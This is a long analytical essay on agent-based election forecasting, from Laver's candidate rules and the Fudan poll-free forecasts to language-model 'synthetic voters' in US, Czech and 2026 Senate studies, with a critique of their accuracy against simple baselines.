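A study of the 2012 Republican presidential nomination contest has candidates who move, unlike Mitra's parties, and tests Laver's rules (Sticker, Aggregator and Hunter) against real polls. It covers the "invisible primary", the year or so before the first state votes, when candidates raise money, collect endorsements and debate on television.

The model has 1,000 voters in a space with an economic and a cultural dimension, and each supports the nearest candidate. The candidates start from positions estimated from data and move once a week for 45 weeks, the period covered by the national polls from March 2011 to January 2012. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the assignment of rules that best fits the polls. It keeps the settings that come closest, alters them slightly and tries again, scoring each setting by the average of 2,500 runs.

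In the best version of the basic model, the simulated support for a candidate was off by a little under four points on average. The winner, Mitt Romney, and most of his rivals came out as Hunters, contrary to the common view that only Romney was adjusting his positions. The designers also tried candidates who were content with a modest share, moved at different speeds, had their own policy goals or had personal appeal, but none of these additions improved the fit by more than a quarter of a point.

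The basic model did not reproduce the most dramatic part of the race, when Rick Perry, Herman Cain and Newt Gingrich each surged in the polls and collapsed between September and November. The designers then gave each surging candidate a temporary boost in appeal, and the average error fell by about a point and a half. But they had taken the timing of the boosts from the history of the race, so the improvement does little to explain why candidates surge.

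The designers acknowledge that their search was not a test on fresh data. A more basic problem is that Laver's rules describe how candidates move, and nobody has a weekly record of where the candidates stood. The evidence that Romney was a Hunter is that a Hunter starting from his position would have polled roughly as he did. All three rules fitted Perry's polls about equally well, which is an example of equifinality in a single candidate's results.

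The designers also compared the simulation's final results with the votes in the actual primaries. Once they had specified which candidates would last, the program correctly placed Romney first and Ron Paul last of the four, but it overestimated Gingrich's share by four points and put him ahead of Rick Santorum. Simply picking the leader in the national polls at the end of the invisible primary, who has almost always won the nomination, would also have predicted Romney's win.

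They also removed candidates to see what would have happened. Romney won a majority against Gingrich and Santorum, and against Santorum and Paul. Gingrich was the only conservative who could beat him, and only in a two-way race. These results depend on every supporter of a removed candidate moving to the nearest remaining one, but the surges that the model couldn't explain on its own suggest that Republicans were also choosing on other grounds.

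### Forecasting Taiwan without polls

Few agent-based election forecasts have been published before the vote. The best-known come from Fudan University in Shanghai, where the political scientist Shiping Tang founded and leads a centre for the analysis of complex decisions, according to Pekingnology's *Taiwan & US elections forecasting WITHOUT opinion polls*. Gao, Wang and colleagues began publishing forecasts with Taiwan's 2016 general election, and believe they were the first to forecast real elections with an agent-based model. Their 2022 paper, *Forecasting elections with agent-based modeling*, describes the method and two forecasts from 2020.

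The simulated voters have attributes such as age, sex, education and occupation. To estimate how each attribute affects the vote, the researchers run a regression that predicts a party's share of the vote in past elections from that attribute alone. They use only the sign of the relationship and whether its p-value is at most 0.15 to set a "voting preference interval". (The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a relationship at least as strong.)

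| Relationship with the party's vote | p-value at most 0.15 | p-value above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2% to 5% | 0% to 2% |
| Negative | −5% to −2% | −2% to 0% |

The program adds up the intervals for all of a simulated voter's attributes. For example, intervals of 2 to 5, −2 to 0 and −5 to −2 add up to a range of −5 to 3. If the program draws her preference uniformly from that range, she votes for the party three times in eight and against it five times in eight. She stays at home only if her preference is exactly zero, which almost never happens with uniform draws, so turnout would be almost 100%.

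Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are crude. Taiwan had held only six direct presidential elections before 2020, so anything that rose steadily along with a party's vote, such as the share of graduates, will look like a cause of it. The researchers rely on the next stage to remove bad models. They simulate past elections with many models, averaging 100 runs for each, and discard any model that misses a real result by more than 10 points. Then they add the economy and require an error below 5 points. Finally, they add the candidates' characteristics and shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis, and keep only models with an error below 2.5 points.

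The later stages also use one regression per variable and add up the effects, which can count the same cause twice. For example, if the governing party loses three points because of a recession, and growth falls and unemployment rises in every recession, a regression on growth alone gives a loss of three points. A regression on unemployment alone gives the same loss, so adding the two effects gives a loss of six points.

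For the Taiwanese election of January 2020, Gao and colleagues built two groups of models, one that included voters' occupation and one that included their religion instead. They kept 13 models from the first group and 611 from the second. The corrected average forecasts for the incumbent, Tsai Ing-wen, were 56.92 and 56.26 per cent. She won 57.13 per cent, 0.21 and 0.87 points more than forecast. The figures they had put online two days before the vote, 56.86 and 56.42 per cent, were also within one point of the result but contained an averaging mistake that they later corrected.

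That is a very good result for a genuine forecast, but repeating Tsai's 2016 share of 56.12 per cent would have been almost as accurate, with an error of 1.01 points. A repeat was less obvious at the time than it looks now, because her party had lost badly in the 2018 local elections. Still, one election is not enough to show that a method with an error of 0.9 points is better than one with an error of 1.0.

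### Six American states

The group's second forecast, published two days before the American presidential election of November 2020, provides more evidence. It covered six states, and Gao and colleagues stress that it named the right winner in all of them. The table shows Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote alongside the forecast of the group A models, which include occupation. The last two columns give a baseline forecast that simply repeats the 2016 shares from the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017).

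| State | Forecast | Result | Miss | 2016 share | Miss if repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 45.46 | 48.67 | 3.21 | 50.12 | 1.45 |
| Ohio | 50.75 | 54.14 | 3.39 | 54.27 | 0.13 |
| Pennsylvania | 47.96 | 49.47 | 1.51 | 50.38 | 0.91 |
| Indiana | 51.65 | 58.20 | 6.55 | 60.12 | 1.92 |
| West Virginia | 61.69 | 69.81 | 8.12 | 72.16 | 2.35 |
| Missouri | 55.60 | 57.94 | 2.34 | 59.82 | 1.88 |
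| Average | | | 4.19 | | 1.44 |

(The results are those in the article, from counts that were 95 to 99 per cent complete. The final totals differ by about a tenth of a point at most.)

Using each state's 2016 result as the forecast was more accurate than the simulation in every state, with an average error about a third as large. The group B models, which replace occupation with ethnic background and cover five of the states, missed by 3.3 points on average. All eleven forecasts erred in Joe Biden's favour.

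The article gives an interval around each forecast, and the actual result falls outside all eleven. In every state the interval runs from 97.5 to 102.5 per cent of Biden's forecast share, apart from rounding. The intervals therefore seem to be a fixed allowance of 2.5 per cent either way, perhaps carried over from the screening margin, rather than a measure of how much the models disagreed or how wrong they had been before.

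The simulation named more winners correctly than the 2016 baseline, which gives Michigan and Pennsylvania to Trump. Clinton had lost both narrowly, and the Center for Politics at the University of Virginia calculated that Biden improved on her two-party share in 44 of the 50 states. But a baseline adjusted for national polls also names all six winners. Clinton won the national vote by two points, and the final national polls in 2020 had Biden ahead by about eight, a shift of three points in each candidate's share. Subtracting three points from Trump's 2016 share in every state gives an average miss of 1.6 points. Although the polls were wrong by three or four points on the national margin, the adjusted baseline comes closer than the simulation in five of the six states.

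Calling the winner is a weak test in four of these states, because Trump won them by eight points or more. It is a harder test in the other two, which were close. Pennsylvania's official returns, in Pennsylvania Elections' *2020 Presidential Election*, put Biden ahead by 80,555 votes out of 6.8 million, or 1.2 points. A method with a typical error of four points needs luck to call such a close race correctly, and here the error happened to favour Biden. The same lean brought the Ohio forecast within a point of naming the wrong winner.

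The models may have leaned one way because of the economic data. Gao and colleagues used figures from the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic had caused the sharpest fall in American output on record. A rule that punishes the governing party for a bad economy, fitted to ordinary recessions, would have greatly lowered Trump's predicted vote. Another possible reason is that the rules come from older elections. West Virginia voted for a Democratic president as late as 1996 and had become one of Trump's strongest states by 2016, so a model that averages over the whole record will put it somewhere in between. The first explanation would produce a similar error everywhere, while the second would produce the largest errors where voters had changed sides, which is what happened in West Virginia.

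### What screening proves

The more models are tested, the less it means that one of them passes the 2.5-point test. A model with entirely wrong rules might produce a vote share for a party that is equally likely to fall anywhere within ten points of the real one. It would pass for one past election in four, because the passing zone is 5 points wide and the full range is 20. If 10,000 such models are tested on four elections, about 2,500 remain after the first, 625 after the second, 156 after the third and 39 after the fourth. Those 39 models have reproduced all four results to within 2.5 points, even though their rules are entirely wrong.

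The number of survivors in Taiwan, 611, is therefore not evidence by itself that any of the models are correct, because the number that would pass by chance depends on how many candidates entered. If 10,000 had entered, 611 would be far more than chance would produce in this example, but if 156,000 had, it would be almost exactly what chance would produce. Some of the survivors may be correct, but nothing distinguishes them from the rest. If ten of the 10,000 candidates were correct and always passed, there would be about 49 survivors, and four out of five would still be wrong.

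This calculation assumes that a model that passes one election is no more likely to pass the next. This assumption fails when results hardly change. If a party won 56, 57, 55 and 57 per cent in four elections, a "model" that has no voters and always returns 56 passes every time. Wrong models that pass the first election will then tend to pass the others, and the number of survivors could be much closer to 2,500 than to 39. Screening is therefore most informative where the vote has swung widely.

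In Taiwan, the 611 surviving models that included religion differed by only a few points on past results, and their forecasts of Tsai's share ranged from 54.06 to 59.74 per cent. The average forecast was good because errors in opposite directions offset each other. In the American states the errors didn't cancel, and the averaged group A forecast came within the 2.5-point margin in only two states, Pennsylvania and Missouri.

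The researchers could check their screening without waiting for another election. They would screen the models on all but the most recent election, then count how many of the surviving models come within 2.5 points of that election's result. In the example above, a quarter of wrong models would do so by chance. If the proportion were much higher, and higher than for a model that repeats the previous result, the screening would have found a pattern that persists from one election to the next.

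### The case for the method

One of Gao and colleagues' arguments for simulating voters is that it doesn't depend on opinion polls or social media, which can be biased or manipulated. This is an advantage, especially where polls are scarce or people are afraid to answer honestly. It would help most if the simulation's errors were unrelated to those of the polls, because averaging the two would then cancel some of both. In 2020, both the simulation and the polls overstated Biden's support. Gao and colleagues point out that their simulation was closer to the result than most polls, but copying the 2016 vote shares came closer still.

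They also value the lead time. Their American models ran in April, July and September, and the Taiwanese forecast was ready about two months ahead. They withhold their results until just before the vote so that nobody can accuse them of influencing it. That is reasonable, since a published forecast reaches all voters, as a poll does. But outsiders can't verify that the forecast was made earlier. A sealed copy, deposited with a journal in September and opened after the election, would establish the date without revealing the forecast to voters.

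The regression forecasts that political scientists publish before each American presidential election commonly predict the two-party vote, contrary to the argument that simulations forecast vote shares and other methods forecast only the winner. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections* describes a set of these forecasts as almost evenly split between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Of the models there that forecast the Electoral College, five favoured Trump and three Harris. Trump won, but with forecasters so divided, several would have been right whichever candidate won. Their errors in the vote share over several elections are a better guide to whose method works. Results from six states in one year are not equivalent to results from several elections, because a single national error can shift all six together.

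The simulation that Gao and colleagues describe lets a researcher see how farmers or graduates voted in the model, but its voters do not react to one another. Each voter has attributes, the economy and the candidates shift everybody's choice, and the program adds up the ballots. With 10,000 voters, chance moves a party's share by about half a point from one run to the next, and averaging 100 runs reduces that to about a twentieth of a point. The average is close to what a spreadsheet could give by multiplying the size of each type of voter by its probability of choosing the party and adding the results. This weakens the most interesting claim made for the simulation, that it brings voters back into forecasting and explains the result as well as predicting it.

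The success or failure of such a forecast may not show whether voters influence one another. Researchers could test this by publishing two forecasts of the same election, using the same simulated voters and data, but letting the voters respond to relatives and workmates in only one. Comparing the forecasts' accuracy over a number of elections would provide evidence about influence that fitting a model to a past result cannot.

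## Voters played by language models

In the simulations described so far, modellers wrote each voter's rule, such as a formula for distance or an interval taken from a regression. Some researchers now use a large language model instead, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it is given. They describe a person to the model in words, ask how that person would vote and add up the answers. Lisa Argyle and colleagues drew attention to the method in 2023 by describing thousands of American survey respondents to GPT-3. Its answers matched the respondents' actual votes about 90 per cent of the time.

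### From a description to a vote share

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FlockVote*, applied the method to the 2024 US presidential election. Their program uses census data and a count of religious membership to give each simulated voter a state, race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion. The prompt lists these characteristics and summarises Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. The model returns the probabilities that the voter will choose Trump, Harris or neither, which must add up to 1. For a white Catholic aged 45 to 54 who worked in construction and had not gone to college, it returned 0.65 for Trump, 0.30 for Harris and 0.05 for neither. The program combines the probabilities of 1,000 simulated voters in each state.

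Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, treated turnout separately when they reconstructed the Czech parliamentary election of 2021. They turned each of 3,880 survey respondents into a few sentences in Czech, written in the first person. These cover age, sex, education, place, work, income, living standard and interest in politics, and end with "In the 2021 parliamentary elections, I voted for:". For respondent *i*, the model returns a probability *t* of having voted and, assuming that she did, a probability *q* for each party. A party's share is then

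Σ *t*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / Σ *t*ᵢ.

Suppose one respondent has a 0.9 chance of voting and would choose the party ANO with probability 0.5, while another has a 0.3 chance of voting and would choose ANO with probability 0.8. ANO's expected vote is 0.45 + 0.24 = 0.69 out of 1.2, or 57.5 per cent. If turnout were ignored, its share would be 65 per cent.

The simulated voters do not interact in either study. Neruda and colleagues sent each profile to the model as a separate query with no memory of the others, and Zhou and colleagues describe their agents as atomistic. The total is therefore a plain sum, like the sincere votes in the example election, and cannot reflect voters influencing one another.

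The modeller still writes part of the agents' decision rule. The FlockVote prompt describes the candidates' positions on abortion, then adds that Trump's may appeal more to conservatives and Harris's to liberals. It includes similar hints for the other two issues, so the model doesn't have to infer which voters a policy suits from the positions alone.

Simulations that use language models still face the old problems of building an electorate. Zhou and colleagues used joint figures for state, race and sex but drew most other characteristics independently, which can misrepresent an electorate in the same way as census totals do. For example, one of their simulated Pennsylvanians is a woman aged 75 or over who works in a production or transport job in public administration.

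### Seven swing states

FlockVote's main run gave Trump six of the seven swing states and Harris the seventh, Nevada, by 0.17 points. Trump actually won Nevada by about three points, a wider margin than in Wisconsin, Michigan, Pennsylvania or Georgia, although Zhou and colleagues call the real result there extremely close. In the paper's full results for the same model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max from April 2024, Harris's lead in Nevada is larger. The table shows Trump's lead in those results and in the official count, in percentage points of the two-candidate vote.

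| State | Simulated Trump lead | Actual Trump lead | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 5.3 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| Georgia | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Michigan | 6.7 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Nevada | −2.0 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| North Carolina | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Pennsylvania | 4.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Wisconsin | 6.6 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Average | | | 2.9 |

The simulation's margins were off by an average of 2.9 points, slightly better than the 3.5-point error from repeating the 2020 margins. It was much worse at ranking the states. Michigan and Wisconsin, the two states it showed as safest for Trump, were the two closest in the real election.

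Counting the states that a simulation called correctly is an especially weak test here, because Trump won all seven and a program that always answered "Trump" would have a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues ran the same voters through nine models:

| Model | States won by Trump (of 7) | Trump's lead in Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | 2 | 5 |
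| GPT-4o | 5 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 7 | 24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 28 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 | 7 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7 | 56 |
| Official count | 7 | 1 |

(The simulated leads are in points of all answers, including "neither".)

Six models predicted the winner of every state correctly, but they put Trump at least 24 points ahead in a state he won by less than one. The two versions of Qwen-Max, released five months apart, predicted different winners in four of the seven states. Zhou and colleagues write that all the models gave Pennsylvania to Trump, but their figures show Harris one point ahead in the September version of Qwen-Max.

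The wording of the prompt matters as much as the model. When Zhou and colleagues tried eight versions of the background text on Pennsylvania, all meant to be neutral, Harris's support ranged from 36.2 to 58.6 per cent. Some versions also left out material, such as the hints about which voters a policy suits, so the differences don't come from phrasing alone. But changing the order of the names in the requested answer also changed the results, though that order can't matter to any real opinion. The woman of 75 or over with the job in production or transport gave Harris 0.5 and Trump 0.3 when the form listed Trump first, and the reverse when it listed Harris first.

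Adding characteristics to the profile didn't reliably help either. Zhou and colleagues report that including education improved a trial on the 2020 election because the simulation then picked the right winner in Wisconsin. But it moved Trump's share further from his actual share in California, Georgia and Michigan. In Georgia, his simulated share fell from 45.4 to 41.9 per cent, against an actual 49.9.

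Simulated turnout in the April model is also far too high, as it was in Gao and colleagues' model. In the April model's seven states, the answer "another candidate or not vote at all" gets only 10 to 12 per cent, whereas about a third of eligible Americans didn't vote in 2024. The error matters because younger and poorer Americans abstain more often than others.

### A million Twitter users

*ElectionSim* aims to give simulated voters more individuality than a list of census categories provides. Its team includes Shiping Tang, whose group made the Taiwanese and American forecasts without polls. The team collected 171 million tweets that 9.6 million users posted in 2020, dropped users who didn't write in English or had posted too little, and kept 30 posts from each of the remaining million or so.

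Twitter users don't state their age or party in a standard form, so the team had to infer them. It had three commercial language models label 10,000 users by sex, age group, race, ideology and party, kept the majority label, and trained smaller programs on the results to classify the remaining users. It then used iterative proportional fitting to set how many users of each type to draw for each state. The fitting did not converge in most cases, but 888 of the 918 totals ended within 5 per cent of their targets.

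The simulation predicted the correct winner of the 2020 presidential election in 47 of 51 cases (the states and the District of Columbia) and in 12 of 15 battleground states. Predicting the 2016 winner in every state and D.C. would have been right in 46 of the 51, since only Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin switched parties. For individual voters, the simulation scored 0.81 out of 1 on questions about the vote. This is respectable, but each simulated voter has a party label, and most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate.

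The tweets also run until 29 December 2020, eight weeks after the election, so some of the information that defines the voters comes from after the event they are supposed to predict. For example, a user who spent November celebrating Joe Biden's victory is easy to label as a Democrat. The language models that helped to label the voters had also learned from text written after the election.

### Remembered results

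Language models learn from news reports and encyclopedias, which contain election results. When a model is asked about an election from before its training ended, it may retrieve the result instead of working it out from the voters. Researchers call this contamination or data leakage. It resembles fitting a simulation to a known result, except that the modeller may not notice it.

To test the models' recall of the 2021 Czech election, Neruda and colleagues asked each one directly for the turnout and result, without describing any voters. GPT-4.1, whose training data ran to June 2024, missed the parties' shares by an average of 0.5 percentage points. In the simulations with 3,880 profiles, the best models missed by about 2.5 points. Neruda and colleagues compare this error with that of good pre-election polls, but the pollsters did not have the result.

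Adding up the simulated voters therefore produced a total about five times further from the truth than the model's plain answer. The accuracy of such a total is weak evidence of whether the simulated voters are realistic. If the model ignored every profile and gave each respondent the national percentages, the total would be almost perfect, but the simulation would show nothing about how voters differ. Neruda and colleagues saw something close to this in the smaller models, whose answers tended to drift towards the average.

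They instead look to the profiles for useful information about differences between voters. Across the profiles, GPT-4o's estimates of support for the centre-right alliance SPOLU had a correlation of 0.76 with its estimates for the alliance of the Pirates and the Mayors. Estimated support for ANO correlated positively with support for the far-right SPD (0.65) and negatively with support for the Pirates and Mayors (−0.81). The same blocs appear in municipal results, and the distances between parties roughly match the Chapel Hill experts' placements.

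This is better evidence than the national total, since a model can't produce it by giving every voter the same answer. But newspapers had reported these patterns too. Neruda and colleagues write that the models only had to compress what others had written about how demographics relate to the vote, not infer the relationship themselves. A strongly negative correlation between support for two large parties also arises partly because each voter's probabilities must add up to 1.

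They also compare the correlations with a panel survey, which found that some 370,000 voters moved from the Pirates and Mayors to SPOLU late in the campaign to back the stronger challenger. Isolated queries can show that the two alliances appeal to similar people, which makes a transfer plausible, but they can't simulate the movement itself. The alliances would appeal to similar people even if the voters had moved the other way or not at all.

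Models can behave very differently under the same instructions. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, assigned 61 per cent of the respondents a zero probability of having voted, so its simulated turnout could not exceed 39 per cent, while the real figure was 65 per cent.

Simulating an election held after the model's training ended removes this kind of leak. FlockVote does this, using a main model from April 2024 to simulate that November's election. The researchers' knowledge of the result can still influence the study, since they knew when they published that Trump had won. Zhou and colleagues call their choice of model "fortuitous", and the September version of the same product would have given Harris five states. Nine models, eight background texts and two orders of names give 144 possible set-ups, some of which will come close to any plausible result. The prompt is then a free parameter,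 and choosing it after the election is calibration.

### Fourteen Senate races

The American midterm elections of November 2026 allowed a cleaner test. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts that the survey firm froze five weeks before the vote. For each of 14 competitive races, the firm drew 1,000 voters from a table of 21 million population cells, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and 2026 party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol then estimated each voter's probabilities.

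| | Simulated voters | Polling averages from the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error of the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners named correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives extra weight to large misses. Its square equals the square of the average lean plus the variance of the misses around that lean. For the simulated voters, the squared error is 8.3² = 68.9, and the lean contributes 5.7² = 32.5. The remaining 36.4 corresponds to a typical miss of 6.0 points around the lean. The same calculation gives 5.1 points for the polls. Correcting both methods for their overall lean would still have left the polls closer, but by less than a point. The lean accounts for about two thirds of the gap in squared error between the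 two methods.

Verasight has a commercial interest in this result. It sells surveys of real people and advertises that its final national polls came closer to the 2026 House vote than the polling averages did. One of the report's three writers, G. Elliott Morris, also conducts polls with the firm. Verasight therefore has little reason to spend months perfecting a method that would replace its product. But it compared the simulation with public polling averages rather than its own surveys, and anyone can check the election returns.

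Verasight took those returns from the preliminary count of 5 November, two days after the vote, and later ballots changed the margins. Both methods leaned Republican, so a late shift towards the Democrats would have increased their errors and a shift towards the Republicans would have reduced them. If late ballots had moved every margin equally, it would have taken a shift of 7.3 points towards the Republicans for the simulation to match the polls' accuracy.

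The ranking in Verasight's table seems safe for these 14 races. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, looked at races with at least 95 per cent of the votes counted by 13 November and found that Senate polls from the final three weeks were still 3.3 points too Republican on average. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, used the count of 24 November, by which time the Democrats had won all six races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups. However, a different election could reverse a gap of this size, because all 14 races shared one national swing.

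Polls also missed. Stevenson found that the final surveys of five national pollsters were off by an average of 2.1 to 7.2 points on the margins in toss-up races. Morris attributes most of the 2026 polling error to wrong guesses about who would vote. In his own poll, respondents who had not voted in 2024 backed the Democrats over the Republicans by 70 per cent to 22, and a large survey of actual voters found a similar split of 71 to 25.

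The simulated voters were least accurate for this group, along with young people and independents. When a person skipped the last election and has no party, a language model has little to go on except how such people used to vote, while a pollster can ask them how they plan to vote now. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article on the website of the forecaster Nate Silver, argues more generally that a simulated sample is a model and produces no new data. Any up-to-date information Verasight's simulation had about the 2026 electorate came partly from a survey of real people, through the figures on party identification.

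### A House forecast that leaned the other way

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, tried to make simulated respondents answer more like people. They gave each one a biography and memories of important events, showed news to some of them, and led them through the stages that survey researchers think people go through when answering a question. One week's answers, weighted to the population, put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead in the 2026 House elections, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average at the time.

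Jonaitis and colleagues treat the difference between the simulation and the polls as a sign of persistent leftward bias. The Democrats have since won the national House vote by about 14 points, so the simulation overestimated their margin by about four and a half points and the polls underestimated it by about five and a half.

The simulation deserves little credit for this. Voters described only by their demographics gave a less Democratic result, and respondents who built their answers from the news gave a more Democratic one than those who relied on memory, although with wide uncertainty. The estimate therefore depends on how much material the researchers put into the prompt. In the same elections, Verasight's simulated voters leaned almost six points towards the Republicans. The House and Senate figures aren't strictly comparable, but the method can miss by about five points in either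 direction, and a campaign can't tell in advance which way.

### Groups that are too alike

Verasight also compared its simulated groups with CNN's survey of actual voters. The simulated differences between groups were mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79, but they were too small. The correlation does not reflect this error, because it would stay the same if every gap between groups shrank by half.

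Suppose that 70 per cent of young voters and 40 per cent of old voters support party A, but a simulation puts these figures at 62 and 48. If each group casts half the votes, A gets 55 per cent in both reality and the simulation. If young people's share of the votes falls to a third, A's real support drops to 50 per cent, but its simulated support drops only to 52.7. The simulation was wrong about both groups from the start, but the errors cancelled out when the groups cast equal numbers of votes.

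Compressing the differences between groups does the most harm when simulation is used for the questions that make it attractive. A party that asks what would happen if more young people voted, or if the number of churchgoers declined, needs to know how groups differ rather than the average. Simulated answers also vary too little within each group. Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated survey answers varied much less than real ones. When they used the simulated answers to estimate how characteristics relate to opinions, nearly half of the estimates differed significantly from those based on real people, and about a third had the wrong sign.

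Language models reproduce typical behaviour well and unusual people badly. Novelli, whose work on simulated focus groups is discussed below, calls this the average persona effect. In politics, unusual people often matter because they persuade others. Churchgoing socialists and far-right trade unionists are rare in any survey, and they may disappear from a simulation that gives each profile its most plausible opinions.

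### A thousand voters, one error

Modellers who use language-model voters rely on errors cancelling out. If the model is too favourable to a party for some people and too unfavourable for others, the average can still be right. Neruda and colleagues cite benchmarks in which language models predict individual survey answers correctly only 30 to 40 per cent of the time, and they state that the individual errors must be largely unrelated for the average to be accurate.

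If all the voters come from one model, they share its leanings. Let *b* be the error common to every voter and *s* the typical size of the errors that differ between them. The average over *n* voters is then typically wrong by

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

With *b* = 5 points and *s* = 20, the error is 5.4 points with 100 voters, 5.1 with 300 and 5.0 with a million. Zhou and colleagues found that FlockVote's results for Pennsylvania stabilised at about 300 voters. This shows that the second term is small, but not how large the first is. For the same reason, 1,000 simulated respondents don't have the margin of error of a poll of 1,000 people.

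Rule-based models have shared errors too. In Soutif and colleagues' model, for example, all the voters moved by the same formula. Real polls can also err in the same direction, and in 2026 they underestimated the Democrats in 18 of the 22 Senate races that Morris examined. A reader can inspect a formula and work out which way it errs, but a language model's lean shows up only in a comparison with real people, and an update can change it. With the same neutral background text, the April version of Qwen-Max put Trump ten points ahead in Georgia, and the September version put him sixteen points behind.

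Averaging the results of several models would help if their leanings differed. In FlockVote's Wisconsin simulation, all nine models leaned towards Trump, so their average lead for him would have been about 25 points too high.

### Voters who see the totals

A few simulations let language-model voters respond to others. In PoliticalSim, which covers seven countries, voters cast a ballot, see the totals and vote again. The totals are a global effect, like the poll that reached all hundred voters in the example election. This setup is interesting because it could show whether supporters of weak candidates will desert them without a rule that makes them do so.

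PoliticalSim can't fully show whether voters played by language models converge on two candidates on their own, because its prompt for plurality elections names the likely winners and discusses wasted votes. A voter who reads that her candidate can't win and that a vote for him would be wasted has in effect been told to vote as Duverger's law predicts. If support then concentrates on two candidates, the result comes partly from the prompt and is emergent only in a weak sense. Weigel and colleagues' voters also desert hopeless candidates, but they do so because they calculate which ballots could change the result, and a reader can check each step.

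Removing the passage on wasted votes and running the elections again would show how much of the effect depends on it. Some doubt would remain, because language models are trained on textbooks that explain strategic voting and may reproduce the theory as well as known results. A modeller could reduce this contamination by describing the election in unfamiliar terms, such as a choice between three sites for a warehouse, and checking whether the voters still abandon the least popular one.

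Interaction between voters can also amplify an error they share. In the example election, C won instead of L when seven of L's supporters changed their preferences. A language model that misjudged those seven voters' preferences would make a seven-point error if the voters did not interact. If they saw the totals and voted again, the model would predict the wrong winner, a candidate who should have received no votes.

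ElecTwit goes further and has language models play the candidates, who campaign on a simulated social network. Most agent-based election models study how people affect one another, and this setup comes closer to that than isolated queries do. It can show that language models in these roles are able to produce a certain kind of campaign, but its few runs can't show how often an outcome would occur. If a candidate won three runs out of three, her true chance of winning could still be as low as 37 per cent, since a candidate with that chance would win all three about 5 per cent of the time.

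Such studies have few runs because language models are expensive to run. A single setting of the simulated 2012 Republican primary, with 1,000 voters, 45 weeks and 2,500 runs, would have taken 112.5 million answers if a language model had chosen for each voter every week. Geyer and Mellacher could run their party competition 110 million times because each voter in it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. With language models, researchers have to trade off the numbers of voters, steps and runs, and the studies with the most voters have so far left out interaction altogether.

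### Flexible voters

The strongest reason for using language models is that nobody has to decide in advance what a voter can respond to. Bouachrine and Adam had to represent the Fillon scandal by a number between 0 and 1 and a rate at which it faded. A language-model voter could read the newspaper story itself, and then a party's manifesto or a rumour about a factory closing, without any new rule. A language model has probably also learned some version of the causal explanations of turnout that Fieldhouse and his colleagues had to program one by one.

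Researchers can also vary one characteristic at a time, as Neruda and colleagues propose. Two descriptions might differ only in the person's interest in politics, which real surveys can't isolate because interested people also tend to be older and better educated. Neruda and colleagues caution that the change in the answer reflects associations in the model, not causes in the world. The change can suggest a hypothesis to test in a survey.

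Another advertised benefit of simulated voters is that they can explain their choices. When asked about his preference for Trump, FlockVote's construction worker mentioned inflation and immigration. Zhou and colleagues treat such interviews as a view into the simulation's reasoning. But the explanation is new text that the model writes to fit the profile and the earlier answer. The older woman's vote changed with the order of the names, yet the model could write an equally sensible explanation for either vote from her profile, and probably neither would mention the order.

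This flexibility makes results harder to explain and reproduce. When Laver's Hunter wins votes, a reader can trace the win to the rule, change the rule and see what happens. A prompt is easy to change too, but a small edit can alter many things at once. Firms also update and withdraw their models, so another researcher may be unable to repeat a study. Bisbee and colleagues got different results from the same prompt within three months.

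Elections offer only one result every few years, so a better test would look at how the simulated voters react to messages. The doorstep and Facebook experiments measured a message's effect on the person who received it and on the people around her. A modeller could pair language-model voters in households, give one member of each pair an appeal to vote and compare the effect on the other with Nickerson's 60 per cent. Because the published experiments may be in the training data, the comparison would have to use an experiment with unpublished results. No study described here has run such a test.

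### When a campaign asks simulated voters

Political parties are already considering simulated focus groups, so the standard of evidence for them is a practical question. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab about *Fake Plastic Voters*, his team's paper setting out rules for when a party may rely on such groups. The rules depend on the purpose, the risk of the decision and how closely the simulated people resemble real ones.

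If a political party wants to understand how people make sense of politics, Novelli's team advises against simulation, partly because silences and embarrassment are among the most informative things in a real focus group. If the party wants help with a decision, such as which message to use, simulation may be acceptable when a mistake would do little harm. The team gives internal brainstorming as a low-risk example, but says that a decision to enter an alliance with another party should never depend on simulated voters.

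Asking a chatbot to invent a persona is the least reliable way to simulate a voter. The most faithful is a digital twin, which copies a particular person from detailed records, but it also raises the most serious legal problems. Novelli prefers an intermediate approach, a simulated population that reproduces the distribution of characteristics without copying any individual. FlockVote and Verasight's forecasts take this approach, and their errors show that a correct distribution of characteristics doesn't guarantee a correct distribution of votes. A five-point error would matter little to a party choosing between leaflet slogans but a great deal to one deciding which of two close seats to abandon.

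Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University, whom Karpas also interviewed, raises a problem that more accurate simulations would reduce but not remove. Politicians help shape how the public thinks about an issue. If they get their idea of public opinion from a language model and repeat it in speeches, real voters will be responding to something that began as a simulation. A party that drops a policy because simulated voters disliked it will also never find out how real voters would have reacted.
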